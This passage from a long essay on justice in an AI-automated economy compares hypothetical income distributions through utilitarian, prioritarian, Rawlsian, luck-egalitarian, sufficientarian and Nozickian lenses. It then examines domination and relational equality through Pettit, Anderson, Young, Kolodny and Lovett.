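| Income of each of the 10 rich | 150 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 35 |
| Total income | 3,600 | 52,200 | 24,400 | 3,500 |
| Sum of the logarithms of incomes | 313 | 357 | 424 | 356 |
| People with less than 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0 |

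In A, the rich own the AI and keep almost everything it adds. Nobody is worse off than today, so some people may hesitate to call A unjust. In B, total income is less than half of A's, but everyone gains a lot compared with today. In C, everyone has the same income, but the country as a whole is slightly poorer than today, and everyone is worse off than in B.

The example makes the strong assumption that the country has no other options. The ten rich people in A have 50,000 between them, and a tax taking 2,200 of that (4.4%) would be enough to raise everyone else to their incomes in B. So the country has to choose between A and B only if something prevents such a tax. For example, the owners might move their data centres abroad, invest much less, or control parliament.

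### Adding up the benefits

Utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. An extra 10 does far more for a person living on 10 than for a person living on 5,000. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, B is clearly best, and A and C are almost tied. Utilitarians would choose A if well-being rose in proportion to income, but hardly anyone believes it does.

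This result depends on how well-being is assumed to rise with income. If it instead rises with the square root of income, extra money loses its value more slowly, and A scores higher than B, 1,133 to 1,073. A utilitarian who opposes A therefore needs to know how much extra money benefits people with more than thirty times the income of today's rich, and nobody has good evidence about that.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This is different from the claim that money does more for the poor, because Parfit's examples measure benefits rather than money. In his examples, a rise from 99 to 100 is as large a benefit as a rise from 9 to 10, but prioritarians, who hold this view, give more weight to the rise from 9 to 10.

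Prioritarians who accept the logarithmic assumption would choose B, like the utilitarians. They would also rank C above A, since even a modest extra weight on the well-being of the poor would break the near-tie. But prioritarianism doesn't specify the weight. Parfit accepts that large enough benefits to the better off could outweigh benefits to the worse off, and says we can only use our judgement to decide how large they must be.

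### Rawls and the problem of luck

Rawls gave the worst-off much stronger protection. He asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He thought they would first protect basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then adopt the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

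The worst-off have 12 in A, 40 in B and 35 in C, so the difference principle favours B. Each rich person receives 2,000 in B, but that is not in itself an objection to it. Rawlsians would consider A unjust even though nobody loses compared with today, because they compare it with the available alternatives rather than with the past. If only A and C were possible, they would choose C, although half the population would have less than they have now.

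Rawls applied the principle to a society's main institutions and only indirectly to outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* points out. A Rawlsian would therefore ask which rules of property, tax and education produced B, and whether other rules would leave the poorest with more than 40. B too would be unjust if the country could share out half of the rich group's income without reducing output, because each of the other 90 people would then receive another 111.

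Rawls's case rests partly on luck. He compared people's starting positions to the results of a social lottery (the family and class they are born into) and a natural lottery (the abilities they are born with). Nobody deserves a lottery result, so he thought fortunate people should gain from theirs only on terms that also help the less fortunate.

Other philosophers, known as luck egalitarians, built their theories around this idea. As Richard Arneson puts it in *Rawls, responsibility, and distributive justice*, lucky people should transfer some or all of their gains from luck to unlucky people. G. A. Cohen wrote that the fundamental distinction for an egalitarian is between choice and luck. Some Rawls scholars deny that Rawls himself was a luck egalitarian.

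Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to work out how much compensation is fair. He argued that the tax system should copy the insurance people would buy if they all had the same amount of money and faced the same risk of having talents the market doesn't value. We can apply the same method to AI by asking how much people would have paid, before anyone knew who would own the successful AI companies, to insure themselves against being in the poor half. In A, half of the people end up with 12 and a tenth with 5,000. Most people facing those odds would surely give up part of the 5,000 to raise the 12.

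A luck egalitarian can't judge the table from incomes alone, because they don't show why anyone is poor. If everyone began with the same savings and the poor gambled theirs away, A might be fair. But the poorer half of American households own almost no publicly traded shares, so most of them never had much chance to invest in AI.

Even people who made real choices could not choose the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who deliberately takes up driving as a hobby when petrol is cheap and then faces an unforeseeable jump in its price. She chose the hobby, but the price rise was bad luck. Similarly, a woman who trained as a translator in 2010 chose her career but not the price of machine translation. Much of AI's effect on wages would be luck of this kind.

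### Having enough and having too much

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, argued that economic equality has no moral importance of its own and that it matters only that everyone has enough. Egalitarians can agree that nobody should have too little, but they reject his claim that inequality among people who have enough doesn't matter.

If 30 is enough, this view rejects only A. It gives no reason to prefer B to C, although everyone is richer in B, so its supporters need another principle to choose between them. Their ranking also depends on where they draw the line. If people need 50, then 90 people fall short in A, 50 in B and all 100 in C. Someone who simply counted the people below the line would rank C last, even though the poorest have almost three times as much there as in A.

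Defenders of sufficiency usually think that people have a right to the minimum no matter how they have used their opportunities. A man who lost his savings on a bad investment would still have a claim to it, whereas some luck egalitarians would say he had none. This is an advantage of sufficiency if governments can't find out who became poor by choice.

Ingrid Robeyns thinks nobody should have more than a certain amount, a view she calls limitarianism. One of her arguments is that money beyond what a person needs to flourish does little for its owner but could meet other people's urgent needs. Another is that great wealth undermines political equality. If the limit were 1,000, both A and B would break it.

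The argument from urgent needs is strong against A, where half the people have 12, but much weaker against B if 40 covers everyone's needs. In that case, the argument against B depends on whether the rich could use their 2,000 each to gain political power. A limitarian also has to weigh the possibility that a strict limit would make the poor worse off because the owners would invest less.

### What Nozick would need to know

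In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold, so nobody can judge it by looking only at who has what. On his view, people become entitled to something by fairly acquiring it when nobody owns it, or through a voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it. If someone has broken these rules, a further principle determines how to put the injustice right.

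The table leaves all of this out. Two countries could both reach A even if the ten rich people built their companies in one and stole them in the other. Their tables would be identical, but according to Nozick, only the first country might be just.

Nozick's best-known argument concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents extra to see Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. Everyone was entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick asks what could be unjust about the result.

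The argument also works if the country starts from C. Ten people develop an AI system, and the other 90 each choose to pay 5 to use it. The ten now have 80 each, and everyone else has 30 plus the use of the AI. To preserve equality, the government would have to forbid these purchases or keep taking the proceeds. Critics reply that a very rich person may gain power over people who never bought anything from him, so they can have a complaint too.

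Nozick's argument doesn't show that A is just. He held that a distribution must actually have come about fairly, and that it isn't enough that it could have. A thief can't keep his loot just because his victims might have given it to him. Anyone defending the fortunes in A therefore needs to know where the AI companies got their data, research, money and physical resources.

Training data is probably the most disputed part of that history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes court decisions that mostly favour companies on whether they may train models on other people's work. In June 2025, a federal court in California held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image model's internal numbers were not infringing copies of its training pictures, because the model did not store them. Courts have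 been less favourable to companies on whether they obtained their copies lawfully.

A company that used pirated books may have violated their authors' rights, and Nozick's theory would then require it to compensate them. The money would go to the authors, not to the fifty poor people, and might be no more than the price of a licence. A court ruling on copyright also cannot settle what authors are entitled to under Nozick's theory, because legislatures wrote copyright law and he holds that rights do not depend on legislation.

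Developers could avoid the problem by paying people who agree to provide data. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of Datavant, a health data company that compensates patients who have opted in when their information contributes to research. The paper also points out that the people whose personal information is in the training data bear the risk to their privacy but are often not the ones who benefit from the AI. Nozick's theory would not treat this as an injustice unless it violated someone's rights.

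Public research is harder to assess. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists it among the many things AI's value may depend on, along with workers, users, shared knowledge, energy infrastructure and natural resources in many countries. Nozick did not think benefiting from something is enough to create a debt. If universities published their results for anyone to use, an AI company that used them did not take anything from anyone.

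But taxes paid for much of the research, and Nozick thought that most taxation violates people's rights. So on his theory, some of the companies' gains may depend on an earlier injustice. He asked what people who benefit from past injustice owe and how far back we must go in correcting it, and said he knew of no thorough treatment of these questions.

Voluntary investment is the easiest part of the history to defend. Investors risked their own money, engineers accepted the salaries they were offered, and customers thought the product was worth its price. A critic would have to object to how the investors' money was originally acquired.

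The last part concerns things that nobody made, such as land and minerals. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people may take unowned things only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick adopted a weaker proviso, which says that taking something must not leave others worse off than if everyone had remained free to use it. Under this version, a man can't claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. A researcher who invents a drug and demands a high price for it does not violate the proviso, because nobody would have had the drug without her.

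An AI model resembles the drug, and the land and energy it needs resemble the water hole. The poor have a little more in A than they have today, which suggests that the owners have met the proviso. The owners would violate it if they took so much land and energy that people without jobs could no longer support themselves by farming and trading with one another. Restrepo's argument that workers could always move to a zone without AI also assumes that enough land and energy would be left for them.

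Nozick could still think that the owners in A ought to help the poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later described several layers of ethics and held that a society may enforce only the layer of negative rights, or rights against interference. Under this view, owners who ignored the poor might be behaving badly, but the government could not tax them for it.

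### Gabriel's case for judging the technology itself

The distribution of AI's gains also depends on which systems people build and how they use them. Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Rawls's principles apply to these choices as well as to later taxes.

Rawls's principles govern the "basic structure" of society, the way its main institutions fit together, assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. These institutions include the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. Rawls wrote very little about technology, and *A Theory of Justice* mentions it only three times.

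Gabriel argues that these institutions consist of people and technology acting together. AI already influences who gets bail, a loan, public housing or welfare, and which job advertisements people see. It also changes how the institutions work. If a credit-scoring system labels a woman a risk, she pays more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Gabriel concludes that AI systems used in this way are part of the basic structure.

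He supports this with two reasons Rawls gave for regulating an institution. The first is that individually fair transactions can gradually add up to inequalities so large that some people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. A society needs institutions that correct this tendency, a task Rawls called maintaining background justice, and AI systems now make many of the decisions involved. The second is that some institutions profoundly affect people's prospects in ways they can't easily escape. An AI system that can end someone's food subsidy clearly does this.

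Gabriel derives four demands from this:

- **Publicity.** Citizens must be able to know and accept the reasons for the systems that shape their lives. A company can't justify a welfare algorithm by pointing to its own profits. Developers should test their systems before using them and explain in ordinary language how well they perform.
- **Basic liberties.** Institutions must apply their rules without prejudice, whether an official or a machine makes the decision. Rawls thought the list of liberties could vary with a society's technology, and Gabriel suggests adding protection from invasive surveillance and manipulation.
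- **Fair equality of opportunity.** People of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. A hiring system that merely ignores these characteristics may not be enough, because it leaves earlier disadvantages in place.
- **The difference principle.** An AI system in a core institution should make the worst-off as well off as any alternative design would. A small improvement on the present situation is not enough.

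According to Gabriel, taxing AI companies and paying the poor would not meet these demands. Some ways of preventing inequality are available only while people are designing a system. Rawls also counted the social conditions for self-respect among the things that justice distributes, and a payment may not restore those conditions. Suppose one design for a hospital's AI gives the poorest workers useful jobs, while another replaces them and gives them the same income as a benefit. The two designs would look the same in the table, but Gabriel could consider the one with jobs more just.

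Ruan reaches a similar conclusion from economics, arguing that distribution is part of how an economy organises production and ownership. Ruan cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on how institutions choose whether innovation favours automation and surveillance or tools that make workers more capable.

The demand based on the difference principle would be very hard to apply to a single product. A company that makes hiring software can't list every possible design, let alone predict how each would affect the poorest people in the country. Governments could apply it more easily to large decisions, such as who may own AI infrastructure. Gabriel acknowledges that the standard is demanding. He also notes a possible conflict between treating individuals consistently and achieving similar outcomes for different groups.

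He is less certain about systems outside the main institutions, such as search engines and recommendation systems. They can strongly affect what people believe and want, but it is unclear whether they help to maintain background justice. He still thinks they must not undermine just institutions, and that citizens should have a say over any technology with a large enough impact. One objection is that this would leave too little room for private experiments. He replies that people's freedom also needs protection from technologies that others impose on them.

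Gabriel wrote about systems that sort people into categories. His argument seems stronger for advanced AI that does most of a country's work, since the rules about who owns the AI would determine most people's incomes. Someone who agrees with Nozick would reject the argument from the start because it treats the benefits of private property as something for society to divide.

### When hardly anyone works

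People often defend high incomes by saying the recipients deserve them. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) explains that a desert theory needs a "desert base", a property of a person that makes them deserving. Effort and contribution are the usual candidates. One objection is that nobody can fully separate a person's effort from the luck of being born energetic or talented.

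Full automation would leave much less human effort to justify unequal shares. Parfit describes a series of cases that begins with resources falling on people like manna from the sky. In the next case, people work equally hard but some have better soil. The later cases involve differences in inborn talent, then in effort, and finally in choice. Inequality is hardest to defend in the first case and gets easier to defend with each later one.

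Most incomes today depend partly on talent, effort and choice. If machines did all the work, an owner's income would be much more like manna, especially if she had inherited her shares. The rich wouldn't be working either, so we couldn't say that the fifty poor people in A deserve less because they work less.

Some owners could still claim to deserve something. The founders and engineers may have worked hard to build the AI, and the early investors took risks or saved money they could have spent. Those are reasons to reward them, but it is hard to see why the reward should grow for as long as the machines run, or why the founders' grandchildren should deserve it.

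Even if this defence fails, it doesn't follow that equality is required. Parfit warns that someone whose advantage has an arbitrary cause has no principled objection to redistribution, but that there must also be a reason to redistribute. A utilitarian who accepts that the owners don't deserve their income would still divide it in whatever way produced the most well-being, even if the shares were unequal.

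High pay can also encourage people to do useful work. A surgeon may operate on more patients if she earns more, and the difference principle allows her higher income if it helps the worst-off. Once machines do the surgery, this argument no longer applies. But the machines' owners may still need an incentive to invest their income in more machines rather than spend it. If they would stop investing when they received less than 2,000 each, cutting their income below that could eventually make the poor worse off.

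This argument is less secure than the one about the surgeon. A public fund with good AI managers might invest as well as private owners do, so reluctant investors may be replaceable in a way that reluctant surgeons today are not. (That would give the government a lot of economic power.) Cohen had a more basic objection to incentives. If the owners say they will invest only for 2,000, they are themselves making the inequality necessary. People who really accepted the difference principle would invest for less.

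Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100%, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts the same. If that happens, defending capital owners' returns would mean defending almost the entire distribution of income.

The defence from property holds up better, because Nozick never claimed that people must deserve what they own, and a gift or an inheritance can give someone a valid entitlement. If A came about justly, it does not become unjust when machines take over the remaining jobs.

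Nozick's best-known argument against taxation becomes weaker when machines do the work. He wrote that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor", since taking the earnings of five hours' work is like taking five hours from the worker. A shareholder who pays tax on the output of robots loses no hours. Nozick also objected to seizing profits, because he thought individuals produce a society's goods by working, saving and organising. That would become less true as AI took over the working and organising, although it would still be true of people who had saved.

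### Levelling down

Someone who cared only about equality would choose C from the three outcomes, although everyone is better off in B. Suppose the country has already reached B, and a solar storm then destroys its data centres and leaves everybody with 35. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the storm made things better in one respect, even though it harmed everyone. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

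Most egalitarians answer that equality is only one of the things they value. They can regret the storm because the loss of income matters more to them than the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) thinks this answer is inadequate. He argues that we should also reject a theory if it makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, and he finds it implausible that the storm did any good at all.

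Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, gave egalitarians a better reply. Many people think it is bad for cruel people to flourish while kind people suffer, even if the comparison harms no one. If they are right, inequality might also be bad without being bad for anyone. This answers the charge that the egalitarian position is absurd, but it won't persuade someone who sees nothing good about the storm.

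Another reply is that inequality is unjust only when people wrongly produce or maintain it. Egalitarians who hold this view can say that the worse off have a claim to be raised up but not to have others brought down, so these egalitarians have no reason to welcome the storm. The view has difficulty with inequalities for which nobody is responsible. Parfit imagines a world divided into two halves that don't know about each other. In one version half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and in the other everyone is at 140. Many would prefer the equal version despite its lower average, but on this view the unequal one is not unjust.

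The Priority View can explain that preference without implying that the storm did any good. It gives extra weight to helping the people at 100 because their lives are worse than they could be, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compares them to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian therefore has no reason to prefer C to B.

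The objection may matter less in practice than in philosophy. Hardly anyone proposes destroying AI's benefits merely to make people equal. Countries are more likely to face choices like the one between A and B, where a person can object to A because the poor have so little, without believing that equality is valuable in itself.

### Does abundance make inequality harmless?

If AI made everyone rich, the remaining gaps might not matter. If every income in B were multiplied by a thousand, the poorest person would have 40,000 units and the richest 2 million, where 30 was once enough. Frankfurt's view implies that nobody would then have a complaint about their share. Mowshowitz expresses the same thought when he says he wouldn't mind somebody else owning a galaxy.

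One reply is that a rich country can still contain poor people. Total income in A is more than fourteen times today's, but half the population has 12. The argument therefore supports inequality only if the gains reach everyone, as they do in B.

Some goods, such as land by the sea or near the centre of an old city, also stay scarce however productive machines become. If the rich want that land, they can bid up its price until other people have to leave, and an income that used to be enough no longer is. What counts as enough can also change with other people's living standards. Adam Smith observed that a labourer in his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen.

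These replies have limits, since a family that can't afford the old city centre may still have an excellent house elsewhere, and most of what a very rich owner buys might be of no use to anybody else. Once everyone has a high and secure income, the appeal to abundance is fairly convincing as an argument about consumption. But in B the ten richest people would still receive 82% of all income, and they could use it to gain power over everyone else even if everyone were materially comfortable.

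## Is it unjust to be well provided for but powerless?

Suppose the four firms in the imagined country pay every resident $90,000 a year, though no law requires them to. They could stop the payments to everybody, or to one person, by changing a setting, but they have never done so in twenty years. The owners live on the same $90,000 as everyone else. Ana, who has no other income, lives well. She has noticed that hardly anybody she knows criticises the owners.

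In a neighbouring country, similar firms pay the same amount, but the payment there is a legal right that the courts would enforce. The two countries' income statistics are identical. Anyone who judges a society only by its income shares must therefore judge these two alike, whether they aim to maximise well-being, help the worst-off or give everyone enough. Luck egalitarians who looked only at incomes would not object to Ana's country, because incomes there are exactly equal.

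These theorists can take account of risk. If there is a 1% chance each year that the payments end permanently, Ana has only a 74% chance of still receiving hers in thirty years, so a legal right to the same sum would be worth more to her. But her complaint then depends on the owners' character, and she would have none if they were certain to go on paying. Rawls could say more, because his theory also protects basic liberties and the conditions for self-respect. Relational theorists start from the fact that Ana depends on the owners' goodwill.

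### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, has spent decades reviving a Roman idea of freedom. In an interview with Persuasion, he explained it using the Romans' own example of a slave whose master is kind and gentle. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. The Romans considered him unfree simply because he had a master.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines interfering with someone's choice as removing one of the options, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. To dominate someone is to have the power to interfere at will, whether or not one uses it. Pettit's modern example is an employer who lets a worker speak freely at election time but could fire her for her political opinions, so she speaks only with his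 permission.

Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs. He thinks the law should protect these well enough for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The protection needn't be perfect, since social norms can also restrain a powerful neighbour. But Ana has very little protection, because the owners can impose a $90,000 penalty for anything she says.

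The owners might answer that they would only be ending a gift, which people don't normally call interference. In *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, Lovett (2025) describes a doctor who makes the only cure for a patient's fatal illness and will supply it only if the patient becomes his servant. Withholding the cure would leave the patient no worse off than if the doctor had never made it, yet the patient is clearly in the doctor's power. Ana's position is similar, because automation has left her no way to earn a living.

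Pettit also replies that welfare laws should support people whose skills a new technology has made redundant, partly so that nobody can exploit their need to gain control over them through a contract. On his view, Ana has a complaint against the state for failing to pass such laws, even if nobody is to blame for the automation.

A distributive theorist might accept all this and count power as one more good to share equally. But equal power could still leave everyone at someone else's mercy. This would happen if each resident had a button that could cut off one other resident's income, and each was the target of exactly one button. The theorist could say instead that the good to share is security from other people's power. She and Pettit would then support much the same laws but disagree about why security matters. She would value it as something each person has, while he would value it because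 it allows people to deal with one another as equals.

### Secure rights, a say, and no superiors

In "What Is the Point of Equality?", Anderson argued that luck egalitarians would help people in a demeaning way. She imagined a state board writing to citizens whose talents nobody would pay for, explaining that more gifted people would let them share in what those people produced. The owners could send Ana much the same letter with her payment.

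Anderson wanted everyone to have guaranteed lifelong access to whatever they need to function as a human being, a citizen and a participant in the economy. Ana has enough money today, but nothing guarantees that she will have enough later. Even a guaranteed income would not give her a part in an economy that machines run. Anderson had little reason to consider this problem in 1999.

Young put more weight on taking part in decisions. She distinguished oppression, which prevents people from developing and using their abilities and from being heard, from domination, which prevents them from helping to decide the rules they live under. Pettit uses "domination" differently. A benefits office that follows a fixed and fair law exactly might not dominate anyone in his sense, but it would in Young's if the claimants had no part in making the law. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts,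 2024) applies Young's theory to automated systems.

The forms of oppression Young lists include exploitation, violence and marginalisation. Marginalised people are those the economy has no use for, and Young thought they would suffer an injustice even if they lived comfortably, because they would still face uselessness, boredom and a loss of self-respect. That could describe nearly everyone in Ana's country. But many pensioners have no jobs and don't feel useless, so much would depend on whether people found other activities that their society valued.

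Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks the basic complaint is about having a superior. In *The Pecking Order* (2024), he argues that neither a fair distribution of goods nor the protection of natural rights is enough for a just society, and that people also have a claim not to stand below anyone in a social hierarchy. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2024), such hierarchies consist in unequal power, authority or regard.

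Kolodny doesn't object to every inequality of this kind. He thinks such an inequality matters less if it is brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape, or if the people involved are equals in some deeper way. For example, a tennis coach may order a player around for an hour, but then the two go for a drink. None of these conditions holds for Ana, because the owners' power over her is permanent and affects everything she buys, and she couldn't escape it by moving elsewhere in the country.

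Pettit and Kolodny disagree about owners who are perfectly modest. As Pettit reads him, Kolodny thinks a person with greater power becomes a superior only if he uses it or welcomes it, or if the weaker person submits. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald regretted the power the law gave him and never used it, Nora would have no superior on this view, but on Pettit's account he would still dominate her. Owners who took no pride in their position might avoid Kolodny's objection in the same way. Whether they did would also depend on Ana, because Kolodny counts gratitude for not using power as submission, and most people would probably feel grateful after twenty years of generous payments.

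All of these theories face the objection that people can be equals in misery. If everyone in a village is hungry and nobody has power over anyone else, the villagers have no superiors to complain about. Relational equality can also conflict with people's interests. *Unjust Equal Relations*, a forthcoming philosophy article, gives the example of a sexist society in which an equal marriage might be worse for both partners because their neighbours would punish them for it. Some relational egalitarians would still consider the equal marriage valuable in itself.

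Anderson's guarantee rules out severe poverty, because a starving person can't take part in politics as an equal. Pettit's welfare laws also rule it out, and Kolodny accepts that people have a separate claim to have their lives improved. But nobody has worked out a principled rate for trading income against security. Suppose Ana could have either $90,000 that the owners could withdraw whenever they liked or a secure $30,000. Many people would choose the secure sum, but if it were only $5,000, most would probably choose the $90,000.

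### Are wealth gaps wrong because they are power gaps?

Lovett defends what he calls the Power View: inequalities of wealth are objectionable because they are inequalities of power. A rich person can pay others to do what he wants, and can make their lives much better by giving them money. Lovett argues that both abilities are forms of power, and that having much more power than someone makes you their superior, as a king is superior to his subjects. He defines wealth as control over resources, so the four owners are enormously rich even though they spend only $90,000 a year.

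This goes further than the common worry that rich people buy political influence. A country can ban large donations and restrict lobbying, and Lovett thinks this is why money buys much less influence in Sweden than in the United States. But no such law can stop rich people from paying others to do things, because being able to do so is a large part of being rich. He concludes that only complete equality of wealth would remove the problem.

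One might object that some people's wealth benefits everyone. Lovett answers that the subjects of a competent and benevolent dictator would be better off than in a democracy, but would still be his subjects. His reply to the levelling-down objection is that destroying part of a billionaire's fortune would benefit other people, even if they received none of the money, because the billionaire would have less power over them. This seems right about the owners' ability to cut Ana off, but less convincing about a painting that one of them keeps in a vault.

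The Power View is hardest to believe when applied to people who never meet. Lovett intends it to cover them, since he thinks each rich person has objectionable power over each poorer one. Suppose a nurse in Lisbon has $1,000 more than a carpenter in Manila, and neither knows the other exists. She could in principle pay him to do something. On the Power View, this makes her his superior to a small degree, and he has a claim against it. Kolodny would disagree, because he thinks one person can be another's superior only if they have a genuine relationship.

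Another objection to the view is that a rich man's power over any one stranger is large only if he picks out that stranger. A man with $1 billion could offer any one of fifty million people a life-changing sum, but if he divided the money among all of them, each would get $20. The stranger can also refuse, and will find that easier if she has a secure income. Lovett himself accepts that a person has less power when he would lose something by using it, and he uses this to explain why elected politicians need not be their voters' superiors.

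Ana has never met the owners either, but her case is much stronger than the carpenter's. The owners already have an account in her name, they would save money by closing it, and she has nothing else to live on. So the Power View is convincing about strangers when one of them controls something the other needs, but much weaker when one is merely richer than the other.

### Coalitions and states

If the mere power to interfere is domination, nearly everyone may be dominated. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him. If a single kind master dominates his slave, it is hard to see why these three don't. But ordinary people are in the same position, because a large enough group of their neighbours could always join forces against them.

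Simpson's realistic example is a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well. Upper-caste villagers might once have lynched him for it. Now they have all sincerely rejected caste, but only their consciences stop them from attacking him. Pettit doesn't count a master's conscience as protection.

Pettit replies that people who might form a group do not yet have a group's power. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer only if each customer knows the others would support him against the newcomer. This explains why the villagers don't dominate the man at the well, though the difference is small, since they could learn one another's feelings in an afternoon. The reply doesn't clear the owners of domination, because they know each other and already run the payment system.

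Simpson's argument is damaging if freedom requires that nobody could possibly interfere, but less so if domination comes in degrees, as Pettit's talk of adequate protection suggests. Suppose each of the four owners has an independent 10% chance of turning against Ana. Her risk of being cut off is 34% if any one of them can do it alone, but 0.01% if all four must agree. She would be safer still if stopping a payment also took the cooperation of hundreds of clerks, but AI has replaced them.

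Parliament could take over the payments, but a state strong enough to overrule the firms could also cut Ana off. Pettit's remedies are the freedom to leave, independent courts that apply general laws, elections, and a right to challenge the government. He thinks they work well enough if people who lose a political decision can reasonably blame bad luck. For example, if the government plans to build a prison behind a woman's house, she should have good reason to think it would have chosen that site whatever officials felt about her.

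Simpson asks who would hold the state to these rules. In Pettit's earlier work, the people did this through voting, protest and, as a last resort, revolution. But people who can act together against a government can also act together against one citizen, so Simpson concludes that either the state or the people will dominate that citizen.

Pettit now answers that citizens can carry out only the plans their constitution gives them, such as holding an election. He compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. This is a good defence of the voters, but it also implies that the people don't yet have the power to make a revolution, because nobody has a ready plan for one. Ana is then only as safe as the elections and courts are, which is less reassuring if the government no longer needs human soldiers or officials.

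Kolodny worries about officials as individuals because he thinks the people who run a state can be others' superiors, though the state itself can't. To keep officials from being citizens' superiors, he requires, among other things, that officials be bound by their own decisions and that citizens have equal influence. But his test for formally equal influence is easy to pass. Two votes have equal influence if they would be equally likely to decide the result, assuming every pattern of other votes were equally likely. According to Pettit, Kolodny admits that even a country with rigged electoral districts could pass this test.

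### Power through algorithms

Both owners and officials would exercise much of this power through software, and to some extent they already do. The philosopher Seth Lazar has written about the people who run algorithmic systems, especially systems that mediate between other people. An online marketplace, for example, determines which sellers a buyer sees. Its designers can change how millions of people deal with one another without giving any of them an order.

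Lazar argues that good results alone don't justify this kind of power. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, and those they govern must be able to find out whether they meet these conditions. The four owners use their power for a good purpose, but nobody authorised them to decide who gets an income. If an AI system stopped Ana's payment for reasons no one could explain, she couldn't tell whether it had followed a rule.

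In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) applies Pettit's theory to AI in healthcare, public administration and other important services. She argues that developers and the organisations that deploy their systems dominate the people affected. These developers and organisations make the important decisions, their systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold them to account, and the wider economy and legal system make it hard for users to object. She therefore calls for "design for non-domination".

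This involves more than changing the software. A clear explanation of why a hospital's system put a patient at the back of the queue doesn't help him if he can't challenge the decision. Inviting patients to a workshop doesn't help much either if the developer is free to ignore them. Maas wants designers to consider law, regulation and ownership along with the system itself. Her proposal is therefore harder to follow than a technical standard, because a single engineering team can't rewrite the law. The amount of domination also varies with these arrangements. If a hospital can easily change suppliers and a court can overturn its decisions, the developer has much less power than Maas's general description suggests.

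Naudts similarly criticizes attempts to fix AI by adjusting its outputs. A bank's system might approve loans at the same rate for every group of applicants, even though many people never had the education or savings to apply. The bank could also equalize those rates without giving anyone a say in how it sorts people.

### A payment, a right and a share

Suppose Ana could receive her $90,000 in one of three ways: as a payment the owners can stop, as a legal right, or as the dividend on an equal share in the firms, with a vote. The table shows how people with different views of justice would probably judge these arrangements.

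| What they care about | Revocable payment | Legal right | Equal share with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income shares only | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Protection from others' power (Pettit) | Unjust | Acceptable if courts can enforce it | Acceptable if courts protect shareholders |
| Guaranteed means to live as an equal (Anderson) | Unjust | Mostly acceptable | Mostly acceptable |
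| A say in decisions (Young) | Unjust | Not enough | Better |
| No superiors (Kolodny) | Unjust if owners or recipients treat the owners as superiors | Better | Better still |
| No gaps in wealth (Lovett) | Unjust | Unjust | Acceptable if all other wealth is equal too |

For Pettit and Anderson, the legal right makes the largest difference, because it lets Ana criticise the owners without risking her income, provided the owners can't ignore the court or buy the parliament that could repeal the law. Young would object that Ana still has no influence over what the firms build or how they use it, and Lovett that the owners still control far more than she does.

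A share could give her some of that influence, but only on the right terms. Directors normally decide whether a company pays a dividend. If Ana's share had no vote, the owners could keep the profits in the firms and pay her nothing. She could sell the share, but she would otherwise be as dependent as before. Even with a vote, she could lose every decision to a stable majority of other shareholders, so she might also want a legal right to a minimum income.

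Each arrangement also protects only the people it covers. If the firms send money to a family abroad, that family cannot vote in Ana's country and probably has no court that would hear its claim.

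## What is owed to people in other countries and later generations?

The family abroad may also live under a government that has no large AI company to tax. How much help such families would need depends on whether poor countries could still grow rich through their own work, as South Korea did.

### Catch-up growth and why it might end

Suppose a tailor in a poor country makes $5 worth of clothes a day with a needle, and $20 worth after her employer imports a sewing machine. A tailor in a rich country already has the machine, so she becomes more productive only when somebody invents a better one. Poor countries can therefore grow faster than rich ones by giving existing equipment to workers who have too little of it, which economists call catch-up growth. Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest, on average, for about 75 years, though many economists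 think the pattern became widespread only in the 1990s.

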